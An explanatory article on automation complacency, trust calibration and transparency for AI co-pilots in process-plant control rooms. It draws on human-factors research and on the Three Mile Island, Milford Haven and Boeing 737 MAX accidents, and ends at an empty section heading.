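# AI co-pilots for control-room operators in process plants: explainability, trust and automation complacency

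## Control rooms, operators and AI advice

A process plant, such as a refinery, chemical works or nuclear power station, makes its product by passing material through tanks, pipes, heaters and reactors. Small crews work in shifts to run each plant from a control room day and night. Computers hold temperatures, flows and pressures at set values, and the crew seldom turns a valve by hand. The operators watch screens, answer alarms, change the set values and send field operators to inspect or repair equipment.

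An AI co-pilot is a system that predicts, diagnoses, recommends or answers questions for an operator who keeps the authority to act. Some co-pilots use models trained on years of a plant's sensor readings, while others use language models and reply in ordinary sentences. Either kind may detect a problem sooner than a tired operator on a night shift. But an operator with a good co-pilot may watch the plant less closely and so fail to notice when its advice is wrong. Psychologists and engineers studied this risk for decades with autopilots and automatic controllers before AI advice reached control rooms, and most of the vocabulary comes from their work.

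### One operator, one falling pressure

*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. One of the simulated faults shows how an upset usually unfolds.

A pump draws liquid methanol from a storage tank to the reactor, and nitrogen flows into the tank to fill the space and maintain the pressure. Nitrogen is used instead of air because air mixed with methanol vapour can ignite. Operators monitor the plant through the distributed control system, a set of computers that also controls it minute by minute. The system's pressure controller compares a sensor reading with the set value and adjusts the nitrogen valve, so on a normal shift nobody adjusts it by hand.

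When the pressure controller fails, the pump keeps drawing methanol but too little nitrogen comes in, so the pressure falls until a low-pressure alarm sounds. The operator acknowledges the alarm and opens the tank's mimic, a schematic drawing with live readings. A failed controller, a stuck valve, an empty nitrogen supply or a faulty sensor could each have caused the alarm. After settling on a cause, the operator follows the written procedure, switching the nitrogen valve from automatic to manual and setting it within the specified range. If the nitrogen has stopped, opening the valve won't raise the pressure, and the operator has to slow the pump to gain time.

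If the pressure keeps falling in the simulator, air starts to contaminate the tank below 0.98 on the pressure scale, and the plant shuts down at 0.97. In a real plant, a separate safety instrumented system with its own sensors and logic trips the plant, or shuts it down, when a dangerous limit is reached. If the trip also failed, the air outside could crush the tank. Amazu and colleagues rank the outcomes from 1 (safe) to 5 (implosion), with shutdown at 4. A trip protects people and equipment, but it stops production, and the crew then has to restart the plant.

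Not all faults are as clear as this one. A single cooling failure near the reactor disturbs many readings at once and can cause an alarm flood, meaning more alarms than an operator can read and act on.

A co-pilot could help in five ways in this scenario. Before the alarm, it could predict from the slope of the pressure curve that the pressure will reach the limit in a few minutes. Once the pressure is falling, it could name the failed controller as the likely cause. It could recommend switching to manual and supply the valve setting. It could answer a typed question, such as what would happen to the reactor if the pump slowed by a third. It could also move the valve itself once the operator approves. The adviser that Amazu and colleagues tested did the first three in some form. It detected the fault early, described the likely consequences and gave a shortened list of recovery steps suited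 to the current situation.

### Four stages of automation

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide the work into four stages that roughly follow the order in which a person deals with a problem. A machine can take over much or little of each stage, so the word "automated" is too coarse to describe the differences between systems.

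| Stage | What the machine does | In the pressure upset |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Gathers, sorts and highlights data | Puts tank pressure, nitrogen flow and pump speed side by side |
| Information analysis | Infers causes and forecasts | Names the failed controller; estimates the time left before the trip |
| Decision selection | Lists, ranks or chooses actions | Places "switch to manual" above "slow the pump" |
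| Action implementation | Carries the action out | Moves the valve |

The model divides the decision stage into ten levels. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At levels 2 to 4 it offers every option, then a short list, then a single suggestion. At level 5 it acts if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person objects within a set time. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person. A co-pilot, as defined above, stays at level 5 or below. Level 6 is a doubtful case because an operator busy with another alarm may let the time run out without deciding anything.

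The degree of automation is how much of the noticing, analysing, deciding and acting the machine does. Two products with the same label can differ widely. One may analyse a great deal but never operate a valve, while an ordinary pressure controller does all four jobs for a single variable. The stage at which an error occurs matters for safety, because a wrong action at the fourth stage moves the valve, while a wrong diagnosis at the second affects the plant only through the operator, who may still catch it.

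Operators may not filter a co-pilot's advice well, because automation, as Parasuraman and colleagues wrote, "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". The stages of automation also overlap in practice. Where each diagnosis has its own written procedure, a co-pilot that names the cause has almost chosen the action. Question answering doesn't belong to any one stage, since an operator may ask for a reading and then for a decision. Researchers who work with real control-room crews still disagree about whether a higher degree of automation makes recovery harder when the automation fails.

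### Words that are easy to confuse

Situation awareness is noticing what the plant is doing, understanding why, and foreseeing what it will do next. Mica Endsley, an American engineer, called these three levels perception, comprehension and projection. The operator at the methanol tank reaches the first level by seeing that the pressure is falling, the second by understanding that nitrogen is no longer replacing the methanol, and the third by judging that the trip will come in about five minutes at the present pumping rate. Each level depends on the one before. In *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017) use these levels to describe operators who are "out of the loop", meaning they have lost at least one level while a machine did the work.

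Workload is the mental effort and time pressure that a task imposes. It is not a reliable guide to how aware an operator is of the plant's state. On a quiet night, an operator with almost nothing to do can fail to notice that the nitrogen valve has gradually moved from 40 to 90 per cent open to hold the pressure steady. Ten minutes into an upset, the same operator may be working as hard as possible and know exactly what is going on.

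*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. Trust is the expectation that a person or machine will help one reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and one has something to lose. Reliance is an action such as following a recommendation or leaving a task to the machine. The two are linked by a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow. An operator may therefore ignore a trusted co-pilot during a fast upset because opening its window takes too long, or follow advice they doubt because three other alarms are waiting.

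Lee and See use "calibration" for the match between a person's trust and the machine's actual ability. Overtrust exceeds that ability, and distrust falls short of it. They also consider the specificity of trust, since a machine may deserve trust for one function and not for another. For example, a co-pilot trained on hundreds of tank faults but only three reactor faults deserves more trust on tank faults.

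Over-reliance means relying on a system when it is wrong or unsuited to the situation. Parasuraman and Riley, whose 1997 paper on the use of automation set much of the terminology, called this misuse. The opposite is disuse, which means rejecting help that would have been good. Disuse is not rare in industry. Lee and See cite paper mills where operators rejected automatic controllers, and Gouraud and colleagues cite power-plant operators who avoided the higher levels of automation because they "don't know what it is doing".

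Automation complacency is checking an automated system less often than its reliability and the stakes warrant. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) reports that most definitions require three things: a person monitors an automated system, the person checks it too seldom, and performance suffers as a result. The third condition defines the cause by its effect, so an operator who checks just as rarely when nothing fails is not counted as complacent. Some researchers therefore compare the actual rate of checking with an optimal one. This avoids the problem in principle, but someone has to work out the optimal rate. If a tank can go from normal to trip in six minutes, a check every forty minutes will usually come too late, and a check every minute takes attention away from the rest of the plant.

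Merritt and colleagues describe complacency as a shift of attention away from the automated task and towards work the operator must do by hand, so it need not mean laziness. This shift may be sensible when the machine is very reliable. Laboratory experiments have found the effect mostly when several tasks compete for attention.

Automation bias is using a machine's advice in place of one's own search for evidence. It can lead an operator to follow a wrong recommendation, or to do nothing when action is needed because the machine has raised no warning. A complacent operator, by contrast, might not look at the tank pressure for an hour because the controller has always held it. Even an alert, busy operator can show automation bias, for example by reading "nitrogen valve stuck" on the co-pilot's screen and sending someone to free the valve without opening the flow trend that would have ruled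 this out.

The distinction between complacency and automation bias is less clear than their separate definitions suggest. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments on both, notes that researchers had usually treated them separately and offers a single model based on attention. In both cases, the operator has not looked at the raw readings. Complacency describes how often the operator looks, while automation bias describes what the operator accepts as evidence when deciding.

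An automation surprise occurs when the system does something its operator did not expect and cannot immediately explain. People easily mistake it for a breakdown. Suppose an operator has switched the nitrogen valve to manual and is slowly raising the pressure when the pump stops. The protective logic has stopped it, as designed, because the pressure briefly reached the lower limit. An operator who does not know about that limit starts looking for a pump fault, even if they have been paying close attention throughout.

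A transparent automated system shows what it is doing, why, and what it expects to happen. For example, a screen that always shows how far open the controller holds the nitrogen valve, and how much travel remains, makes the controller more transparent. An explanation gives the reasons for one particular output, such as a note listing the three sensor readings behind a diagnosis.

### Bainbridge's argument

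*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) makes the classic case that automation creates some of these troubles through its own success. Lisanne Bainbridge was a psychologist at University College London, and much of her short paper is about process plants.

The argument starts with designers who regard the operator as unreliable and try to automate as much of the job as possible. They can automate only what they can specify, so the operator they thought too unreliable for the routine work is left with the hard tasks. These tasks are also an arbitrary set, since nobody chose them because people do them well. In practice, the operator has to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails.

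Operators need manual control skill to take over a process. Bainbridge cites studies in which operators moved a process to a new level. Experienced operators made few adjustments and the process went smoothly to its target, while novices made it swing back and forth. This skill fades without use, so a former expert who has spent years watching screens may have become a novice again. At the methanol tank, this operator opens the nitrogen valve too far, then closes it too far, and can no longer tell whether the fault or the corrections are making the pressure swing. The operator also has to take over at a time when the task requires more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

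Operators also need knowledge to take over from automation. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. They retain little from classroom teaching without practice. Operators must also understand the plant's current state, which takes time. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator called to an automated process by an alarm does not have that time. Bainbridge also feared that the automated plants of the day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire.

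Operators must still monitor the process. Vigilance experiments dating back to the 1940s found that even motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Operators therefore need alarms to alert them to faults, but someone must also notice when the alarms fail. Making operators write down readings at intervals does not solve the problem, because people "can write down numbers without noticing what they are". A good automatic controller can also hide a fault. If the tank develops a slow leak, the controller feeds in more nitrogen and keeps the pressure level until the valve can open no further, by which time the leak may be large.

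Engineers install a computer because it decides faster than a person and weighs more variables. The operator therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules correctly, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If human judgement was too weak to make the decision, it is unclear why it should be good enough to approve it. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need an operator to step in, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

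Some of these steps are better supported than others. The fading of manual skill and the slow growth of plant knowledge rest on observation and ordinary psychology. The half-hour limit comes from laboratory tasks in which people did little but wait for rare signals, and few control-room shifts are that uneventful. Bainbridge conceded that frequent alarms give operators plenty of practice, and that operators running a plant manually also miss changes in readings they are not using. The point about checking applies more strongly to a controller that computes thousands of adjustments than to a diagnosis. An operator told that the nitrogen supply is empty can look up the expected consequences in seconds, and confirming a suggested cause can be much easier than finding it. Whether operators actually make such checks is a question for experiments.

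Bainbridge's 1983 paper deals mainly with automatic control, whereas an operator with a co-pilot still moves the valves and so keeps some manual practice. The operator may instead lose practice at diagnosis. Bainbridge anticipated this in a short passage on computer advice, which drew on a list of four kinds: underlying causes, their relative importance, the actions available, and how to carry them out. People who follow advice react more slowly and less smoothly than people who work out the sequence themselves, Bainbridge wrote, and they get no practice in being "intelligent". Advice can also add work. In one study that Bainbridge reports, performance fell with computer aid because operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well. In a cockpit simulator, an autopilot improved control when the pilot had a lot to do, but manual control was better for a single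 simple task. Bainbridge inferred that help is most useful at high workload.

The paper's remedies are mostly practical. It recommends that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that is impractical, practise on a simulator. Because unknown faults cannot be simulated, operators should also learn general problem-solving strategies. It makes little sense to train people to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence. Automatic systems should fail obviously. Faults that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and if that is impossible and the consequences are unacceptable, the plant should not be built. The paper also anticipates the present interest in explanations by proposing that, if a person must check the computer's decisions in detail, the computer should reach them by methods and at a pace the person can follow, even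 if that is less efficient.

Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where the night crew switched the process to manual control whenever no manager was around. This was technically disuse of the automation, but it also kept the operators in practice.

### Measuring what goes on in an operator's head

Researchers usually measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, a questionnaire from the American space agency. After a task the operator rates six things from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and how poorly the task went. In the full version the operator also compares the six in pairs, fifteen pairs in all, and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. The number of times an item wins is its weight, and the score is

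workload = (sum of each rating × its weight) ÷ 15.

After the pressure upset, an operator might rate mental demand 80 (weight 5), time pressure 90 (weight 4), effort 60 (weight 3), performance 40 (weight 2), frustration 50 (weight 1) and physical demand 10 (weight 0). The weighted score is 1,070 ÷ 15, or about 71. Many studies skip the pairwise comparisons and take the plain average of the ratings, which here would be 55, so scores from the two versions are not interchangeable.

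For awareness there is the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, SART, in which operators rate themselves. The ratings cover the demand that the situation made on attention (D), the attention the person could supply (S), and how well the person understood the situation (U). The score is

awareness = U − (D − S).

On SART's seven-point scales, an operator with understanding 5, demand 6 and supply 4 scores 3. If demand falls to 2 on a quiet shift, the same operator scores 7, even though understanding and supply are unchanged. SART therefore partly measures workload.

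The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) replaces self-rating with questions during the task. A prompt appears, the operator accepts it when ready, and a question follows, such as whether the tank pressure is rising or falling. The screens stay visible, and an operator who knows the answer, or knows where to find it, replies quickly, so the method measures both speed and correctness. The delay before the operator accepts the prompt is a rough sign of workload. The questions interrupt the task, and one about tank pressure may lead the operator to check it.

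Trust scales are questionnaires. Merritt and colleagues used one with six statements, such as "I usually trust machines until there is a reason not to", each rated from 1 to 5. It measures people's general tendency to trust machines. To measure how much operators trust a particular co-pilot, researchers have to ask about that co-pilot, preferably more than once, because trust changes with experience.

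The remaining method is to observe behaviour, using eye trackers to record how often an operator looks at the readings behind an automated function. In studies that Merritt and colleagues review, people who missed automation failures had looked at the relevant part of the screen less than people who caught them. Moving that display to the centre of the screen did not eliminate the misses, so they do not depend only on where people look.

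Eye trackers are awkward to wear for a twelve-hour shift. Amazu and colleagues therefore used the log that a control system already keeps, which showed how long operators took to switch the valve to manual, how many alarms they acknowledged or silenced, and how many mimics and procedures they opened. Logging requires no effort from the operator, but it doesn't capture the use of paper procedures, so the researchers could count opened procedures only for the groups that had them on screen. The entries can also be hard to interpret, because opening many screens may reflect confusion in one person and careful checking in another. Amazu and colleagues suggested that opening many mimics when one would do may indicate poor awareness, yet in their regression on all the logged variables, operators who opened more mimics made fewer errors when the other variables were held constant.

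In the same experiment, the researchers added questionnaire scores to the logged behaviour and used a stepwise procedure to choose the best predictors of error. It kept SART, NASA-TLX, response time and the type of fault, and dropped SPAM. High self-rated awareness went with fewer errors and high workload with more. These links may partly reflect timing, because people normally fill in SART and NASA-TLX after a run, when they have a fair idea of how it went. Someone who has just lost control of the plant is likely to report low understanding and high frustration. Most of the 92 volunteers were also chemical engineering students, who may rate themselves differently from experienced operators.

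Operators' self-reports often differ from their behaviour. The most obvious reason is that nobody can report a reading they never noticed, so an operator who has missed the second fault in an upset may sincerely claim to have understood everything. Operators also do not always act on how much they trust the co-pilot. Lee and See point to lack of time, the effort of engaging the machine, workload and the operator's self-confidence. A person who trusts the co-pilot but trusts their own judgement more will not follow it when the two differ. Merritt and colleagues add that other work can draw attention away from monitoring even when trust is low.

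People's accounts of their checking are therefore weak evidence of how they actually check. Merritt and colleagues tried out new questions on attitudes to monitoring with 475 online respondents, and the answers correlated at −0.42 with complacency, a respectable figure for a questionnaire. But the complacency measure was also a self-report, since respondents read short scenarios and stated how often they would check. The researchers recommended eye tracking as the stronger test.

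Findings conflict on whether people rely more on automation when they are busy. Bainbridge quotes an observation from 1972 that people let the computer do most of the work when loads were light and overrode it much more often when loads were heavy. In the complacency experiments, however, people checked the automation less when other tasks demanded their attention. Both findings may be true, since overriding a machine is different from monitoring it, and the people in the two settings had different things to lose. Parasuraman and Riley found that trust, workload and risk affect one another, and that individuals differ so widely that it is hard to predict who will use a given system and when.

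## Three accidents in which crews misread automated systems

After a major accident, investigators reconstruct, often minute by minute, how people used automated equipment under pressure. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, at the Milford Haven refinery and aboard two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, crews misunderstood what the equipment was doing. None of them had an AI co-pilot, so we can only guess, with hindsight, what one fed by the same sensors could have detected and whether its advice would have been right. It would have had to find the few readings that mattered among several hundred, whereas readers of an accident report already know which ones they were.

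### Three Mile Island, 1979

At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, pumps drove water around a closed loop through the reactor, which heated it. High pressure kept the water from boiling. A tank on the loop, called the pressurizer, held water at the bottom and steam at the top and kept the pressure steady. If the pressure rose too far, a relief valve on top of the tank opened.

At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. The steam generators could no longer carry away enough heat, so the pressure in the loop rose and the relief valve opened. Eight seconds after the first pump stopped, the reactor shut down automatically. The valve should have closed five seconds after that, but it stuck open, and the loop lost water through it for 2 hours and 22 minutes.

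The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, which reported in October 1979, found that the control-room light for the relief valve showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close. The operators took it to mean that the valve was shut. The Commission noted that the plant had installed the light after the valve stuck open a year earlier. Such a light is cheap to install because the signal already exists in the control wiring, but it is wrong only when the valve sticks, which is when operators most need to know the valve's position.

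Two minutes into the accident, with the pressure falling sharply, the emergency injection pumps started automatically and sent about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the loop. This was the right response to a leak. But the water level in the pressurizer was rising, and the operators had been trained never to let the loop fill completely, because its pressure would then be hard to control. About two and a half minutes later they stopped one pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. The President's Commission concluded that, even with the valve stuck open, the core would not have been damaged if they had left the pumps alone.

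The operators relied on the pressurizer level because no instrument measured the water level in the core, as the *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explains. At first the level rose because the pumps were adding water faster than the valve released it, and because the water expanded as it heated up. After about five and a half minutes, the pressure was so low that water in the reactor began to boil. Steam then pushed water from the reactor into the pressurizer, so the level kept rising while the reactor emptied. The crew thought the loop held too much water and began to drain some off.

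Other readings indicated that the valve was open. One procedure listed a temperature of 200°F in the drain pipe below the valve as a sign of this. The shift supervisor was used to readings of about 198°F, because one of the valves leaked slightly, and attributed that morning's higher reading to heat left from the valve's brief opening. The recorded temperature reached 285°F. Meanwhile, more than 100 alarms had gone off, and the operators had no way to pick out the important ones. Craig Faust, one of the operators, later testified, "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel." The printer that logged the alarms fell more than an hour behind.

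Other investigators blamed the accident on operator error. The President's Commission agreed that the accident would have been minor if the crew had kept the emergency cooling on, but it did not consider operator error the fundamental cause. It pointed to poor training, unclear procedures and a warning that nobody had passed on. In September 1977 a relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant, whose reactor came from the same manufacturer. The pressurizer level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators interfered with the injection. Little harm followed because the reactor was at only 9 per cent power and the crew closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes. The manufacturer and the NRC investigated, but neither told other plants what their operators should do if the same thing happened.

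A co-pilot's advice would have depended on what its builders had given it. Built from the plant's own procedures and training material, it would probably have recommended cutting the injection, as the crew did. If its builders had labelled the signal behind the light "relief valve position", it would have ruled out the true cause at the start. The plant's superintendent of technical support had never seen high level and low pressure together. A model trained on the plant's past readings could have flagged the combination as abnormal, but it would have had no example from which to name the fault.

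A co-pilot that compared the water's temperature and pressure with its boiling point could have reported boiling in the reactor about a minute after the crew cut the injection, long before the core was uncovered. With the hot drain pipe and the water on the containment building floor as further evidence, it could have advised the crew to close the backup valve and restore the flow. That advice would have been right, but it would have contradicted the light, the pressurizer level and the operators' training, and the crew had just overruled an automatic system that was right. In Parasuraman and Riley's terms, overruling that system was disuse, though in the same few minutes the crew were also relying too heavily on the light.

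### Milford Haven, 1994

On the morning of 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disturbed several units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, and the operators spent the next few hours trying to steady them. Meanwhile, liquid hydrocarbons kept flowing into a process vessel whose outlet valve was shut, although the operators' screens showed it as open. Once the vessel was full, the liquid could leave only through the pressure-relief system and into the flare line, a pipe that carries unwanted gas to a flame and cannot handle that much liquid. The line broke, and about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded.

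*The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a case summary from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, lists several causes besides the valve. The company had maintained equipment and instruments poorly and modified the plant without assessing the consequences. The control-room graphics gave no overview of the process, the operators had too many alarms to respond effectively, and the crew tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

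The missing overview matters because each screen shows only one part of the plant in detail. To discover that liquid was entering the vessel but not leaving, an operator had to suspect it, open the right screens and compare their figures. A single display showing the flow in, the level and the flow out would have made the contradiction visible to someone who was not looking for it.

By the usual count, the two operators received 275 alarms in the eleven minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. Even if they had split the alarms evenly, each would have had less than five seconds to read an alarm, work out what it meant and decide what to do.

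A flood like this can arise even if every alarm is reasonable by itself, because engineers usually set alarm limits one reading at a time. A vessel that fills up and blocks the flow disturbs levels, pressures, temperatures and flows upstream and downstream, and each crosses its own limit. A reading that hovers around its limit can set off the same alarm repeatedly. The alarms take attention away from the plant, and because the one that matters looks and sounds much like the rest, operators start to acknowledge them just to stop the noise.

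A co-pilot at Milford Haven would have received the same false valve reading as the crew. It could have caught the error with a mass balance, which compares what enters a vessel with what leaves it and with the change in level. If 50 tonnes an hour go in, nothing comes out and the valve reads 60 per cent open, at least one of the instruments must be wrong. The co-pilot should then advise the crew to stop the feed and send someone to look at the valve. But a mass balance needs working flow and level meters, and some of them may have been unreliable, given HSE's finding on maintenance.

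A co-pilot that only grouped and ranked alarms, as several commercial products now aim to do, would have given the two operators time to think. It might still have misled them, because if it treated the outlet as open, it could have placed the cause elsewhere and ranked the vessel's own alarms lower. A co-pilot designed to suggest the next step in restoring each unit may be correct at every step and still keep the crew from deciding to shut the plant down, as they needed to do.

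### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward. They tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, was already high. Boeing wanted the aircraft to handle like its predecessors, so it added a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). In manual flight with the flaps retracted, MCAS responded to a high measured angle of attack by moving the horizontal tail surface to bring the nose down. The pilots could stop the movement with their trim switches, but if the measured angle stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

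The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes the two crashes. On Lion Air flight 610, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right for the whole flight. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in the last six minutes, and the crew countered each push until the final few. All 189 people on board died. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, the two sensors differed by about 59 degrees, and 157 people died. MCAS took its input from only one of the two sensors, according to NRC's *Boeing 737 Crashes* (2022). Boeing had planned an alert for when the sensors disagreed by more than 10 degrees for at least 10 seconds, but some aircraft lacked it.

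The pilots did not know what was pushing the nose down. According to Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, the flight crew manual did not mention MCAS, and Boeing left it out of the training for pilots who moved to the MAX from older models. Boeing assumed that if MCAS misfired, pilots would recognise a runaway stabilizer, a known fault with an established procedure. It tested this in a simulator that reproduced only the movement of the tail surface. In the real flights, as the NTSB pointed out, the faulty sensor also set off airspeed and altitude alerts and the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall. On the accident aircraft's previous flight, another Lion Air crew had the same fault. After several nose-down movements, the captain cut power to the electric trim, restored it, saw the problem return and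 cut it again. That crew landed safely, but only after working out from the aircraft's movements what was happening.

### How automation surprises develop

Nadine Sarter, David Woods and Charles Billings had described this kind of confusion in 1997 under the name "automation surprises". *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) summarises the research, which drew on conversations with pilots, surveys, incident reports and simulator studies. The problem usually starts some time before the pilot notices it, when the pilot enters a wrong setting or the system changes mode by itself. From then on, the pilot expects the aircraft to do something other than what the system is set to do. The pilot asks "What is it doing now?" only later, when the aircraft flies through the altitude at which it should have levelled off.

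Crews usually discovered the mismatch from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from the displays, which left them less time to recover. Woods and Sarter found the risk greatest when three conditions were combined: the system acts without an instruction immediately beforehand, its users don't fully understand how it works, and its displays give weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. MCAS met all three, although pilots did get some feedback. A large trim wheel beside them turned whenever the tail surface moved, which showed that something was trimming the aircraft but not what or why.

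Process plants meet the first condition all the time. They usually leave more time to recover than a low-flying aircraft does, but a mismatch can also go unnoticed for longer, as with the slow leak in the methanol tank. Woods and Sarter observed that dealing with a computer tends to take the most work when the process is in most trouble. An operator who has to type a question to learn what a co-pilot is assuming would therefore tend to be typing during the busiest minutes of the shift.

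These studies show how surprises happen, but accidents are a poor guide to how often they happen. In testimony to the US Congress about the MAX, Endsley cited a list of 26 automation-related accidents at major airlines in a period beginning in 1972. Such a list leaves out the flights on which automation prevented a crash. Woods and Sarter themselves reported that most breakdowns between crews and automation had no significant consequences, mainly because experienced people caught them.

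### What the nuclear industry took from the MAX

Skraaning and colleagues, who study control rooms, used the crashes to distinguish two meanings of transparency. "Seeing-into" transparency, the usual sense in control-room research, means displaying the automation's workings. "Seeing-through" transparency means making the automation so unobtrusive that the person seems to act on the task directly. MCAS followed the second approach, on the mistaken assumption that it was fail-safe and would never need pilots to intervene. Boeing had considered a warning light for MCAS failure, but merged it with the failure light of an older trim system.

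They thought designers could leave some automatic actions hidden. Electronic stability control in cars brakes individual wheels automatically and saves thousands of lives a year, and they saw little reason to explain its actions to drivers. They suggested that even a hidden MCAS might have been safe if it had required several sensors to agree. A plant that displayed every automatic action would overload its operators. They advised the nuclear industry to test each system in realistic conditions, with people in the loop, to decide what it should reveal. They also warned regulators that hidden automation may appeal to designers who care more about functions than about whether operators understand them.

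NRC staff, in their own review, found no significant gaps in the rules for digital controls in nuclear plants, though they found it hard to compare the safety functions of an aircraft with those of a reactor. They still recommended closer links between the engineers who review digital equipment and the specialists who review how people use it. Boeing's simulator test supports that recommendation, because the software did what its designers intended, and their mistake was in what they expected of pilots.

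An AI co-pilot connected to both sensors would have detected within seconds that one of them was wrong. A disagreement between two sensors does not show which one is faulty, but on the Ethiopian flight the left one read 74.5 degrees, an impossible angle for an airliner in a normal climb. The co-pilot could then have identified which instruments to ignore. It would have needed information about MCAS to identify the cause of the nose-down movements, and a language model that relied on the aircraft's manual would not have had it. It would more likely have offered the checklists for unreliable airspeed and disagreeing altitudes, which fitted the symptoms but would not have stopped the tail surface from moving.

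To help the Ethiopian crew, an AI co-pilot would have had to tell them when to cut power to the electric trim, not just to cut it. The crew cut it while the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, and then had to keep pulling on the control column to hold the aircraft level. Data from the last half-minute suggest that they switched the power back on, after which MCAS acted again. It would have been better to trim the aircraft level with the electric trim switches first and then cut the power.

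### Matching the remedy to the failure

All three cases involved false data: a light that showed the command sent to a valve rather than its position, a valve shown open while shut, and a faulty sensor. The remedy is an independent measurement, such as a switch on the valve itself, a second sensor that the software actually uses, or a mass balance. Explanations do not help much on their own. At Milford Haven, a co-pilot might have listed "outlet valve open" among the reasons for its diagnosis. The operators' screens would have shown the same thing, giving them false confirmation unless someone went to look at the valve.

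Too much data was the main problem at Milford Haven and a lesser one at Three Mile Island. The remedy is fewer, better-ranked alarms and an overview of the process. Extra sensors would make an alarm flood worse if each had its own alarm. Where the automation's actions are hidden, crews need displays and training that show what it does, when it will act and how to stop it. Better sensors would probably have prevented both MAX crashes, but the pilots would have known no more about MCAS the next time it acted unexpectedly.

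The remedies also compete for screen space and the operator's attention. Displays that show what the automation is doing add information when the crew may already have too much, and experimenters have since tested how much of it operators can use. Alarm filtering has the opposite drawback, because the filter is itself automation that operators cannot see working. If a co-pilot hides 250 of 275 alarms, the operators can read the other 25, but they need a quick way to see what it has hidden and why.

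## Laboratory experiments on trust and checking

An accident investigator sees one crew, one fault and one outcome, whereas experimenters can give every participant the same fault at a chosen moment and record what each person looked at beforehand. In work published in the 1990s, Bonnie Muir, John Lee and Neville Moray ran such experiments on a simulated dairy plant to learn when people leave a process to an automatic controller. Psychologists in Berlin later used a simulated life-support system to count how many readings people opened before accepting a machine's diagnosis. That task is closer to the work of an operator with a co-pilot.

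### The pasteurisation plant

Jieun Lee (2020) rebuilt the dairy simulation in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*. A pump sends raw milk from a vat to a heater. Milk between 70 and 85°C goes on to the output vat, hotter milk burns and goes to waste, and cooler milk returns to the start. Participants adjust the heating by hand, and can either type in each new flow rate for the pump or leave it to an automatic controller. They must pasteurise as much milk as possible, so a faulty pump can lower their score.

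John Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment had two pumps and a heater, each with an automatic and a manual setting. Yang, Schemanske and Searle summarise the design in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021). Each participant ran 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after every trial. A pump failed to respond accurately on trial 26, and a second fault began on trial 40. Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and fell sharply after each fault.

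Trust took several trials to recover after a fault. Lee and Moray fitted a statistical model in which trust depended on trust in the previous trial, how much the plant produced and whether a fault occurred. Because trust carried over from one trial to the next, a single good trial could not fully restore it. Participants also regained some, but not all, of their trust while a fault continued, presumably because they had learned what the faulty pump would do.

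Muir and Moray varied the kind of fault. The pump could deliver the requested flow or be off by a constant or random amount, and the display could misreport the flow in the same two ways. Participants used automation they trusted and rejected automation they distrusted. They also watched the automation less when they trusted it, which made them less likely to see it fail.

Muir and Moray's experiment had only six participants, all male engineering students, and some of its results have not held up. They found that trust in a new machine rested at first on faith that it would cope with future situations. In Jieun Lee's first replication, which had usable data from nine participants, trust rested from the start on dependability, meaning whether people could count on the pump to do its job. Muir and Moray's students ran the pump automatically for about 12 per cent of the time, compared with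 64 per cent in the first replication and 27 per cent in a second one with engineering students. Jieun Lee attributes the increase to people's greater familiarity with automation since the 1980s, but that cannot explain the gap between the two replications, which took place within a few years of each other.

The first replication also showed that trust does not always depend on what affects production. A pump that always delivered 10 per cent too much reduced the production score to about 91 per cent, compared with 95 per cent for a pump with a small random error. Neither error changed overall trust significantly, but a randomly wrong display lowered it from 83 to 75 out of 100. Participants apparently reacted more to visible irregularity than to a steady error that reduced their milk output.

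### Trust minus self-confidence

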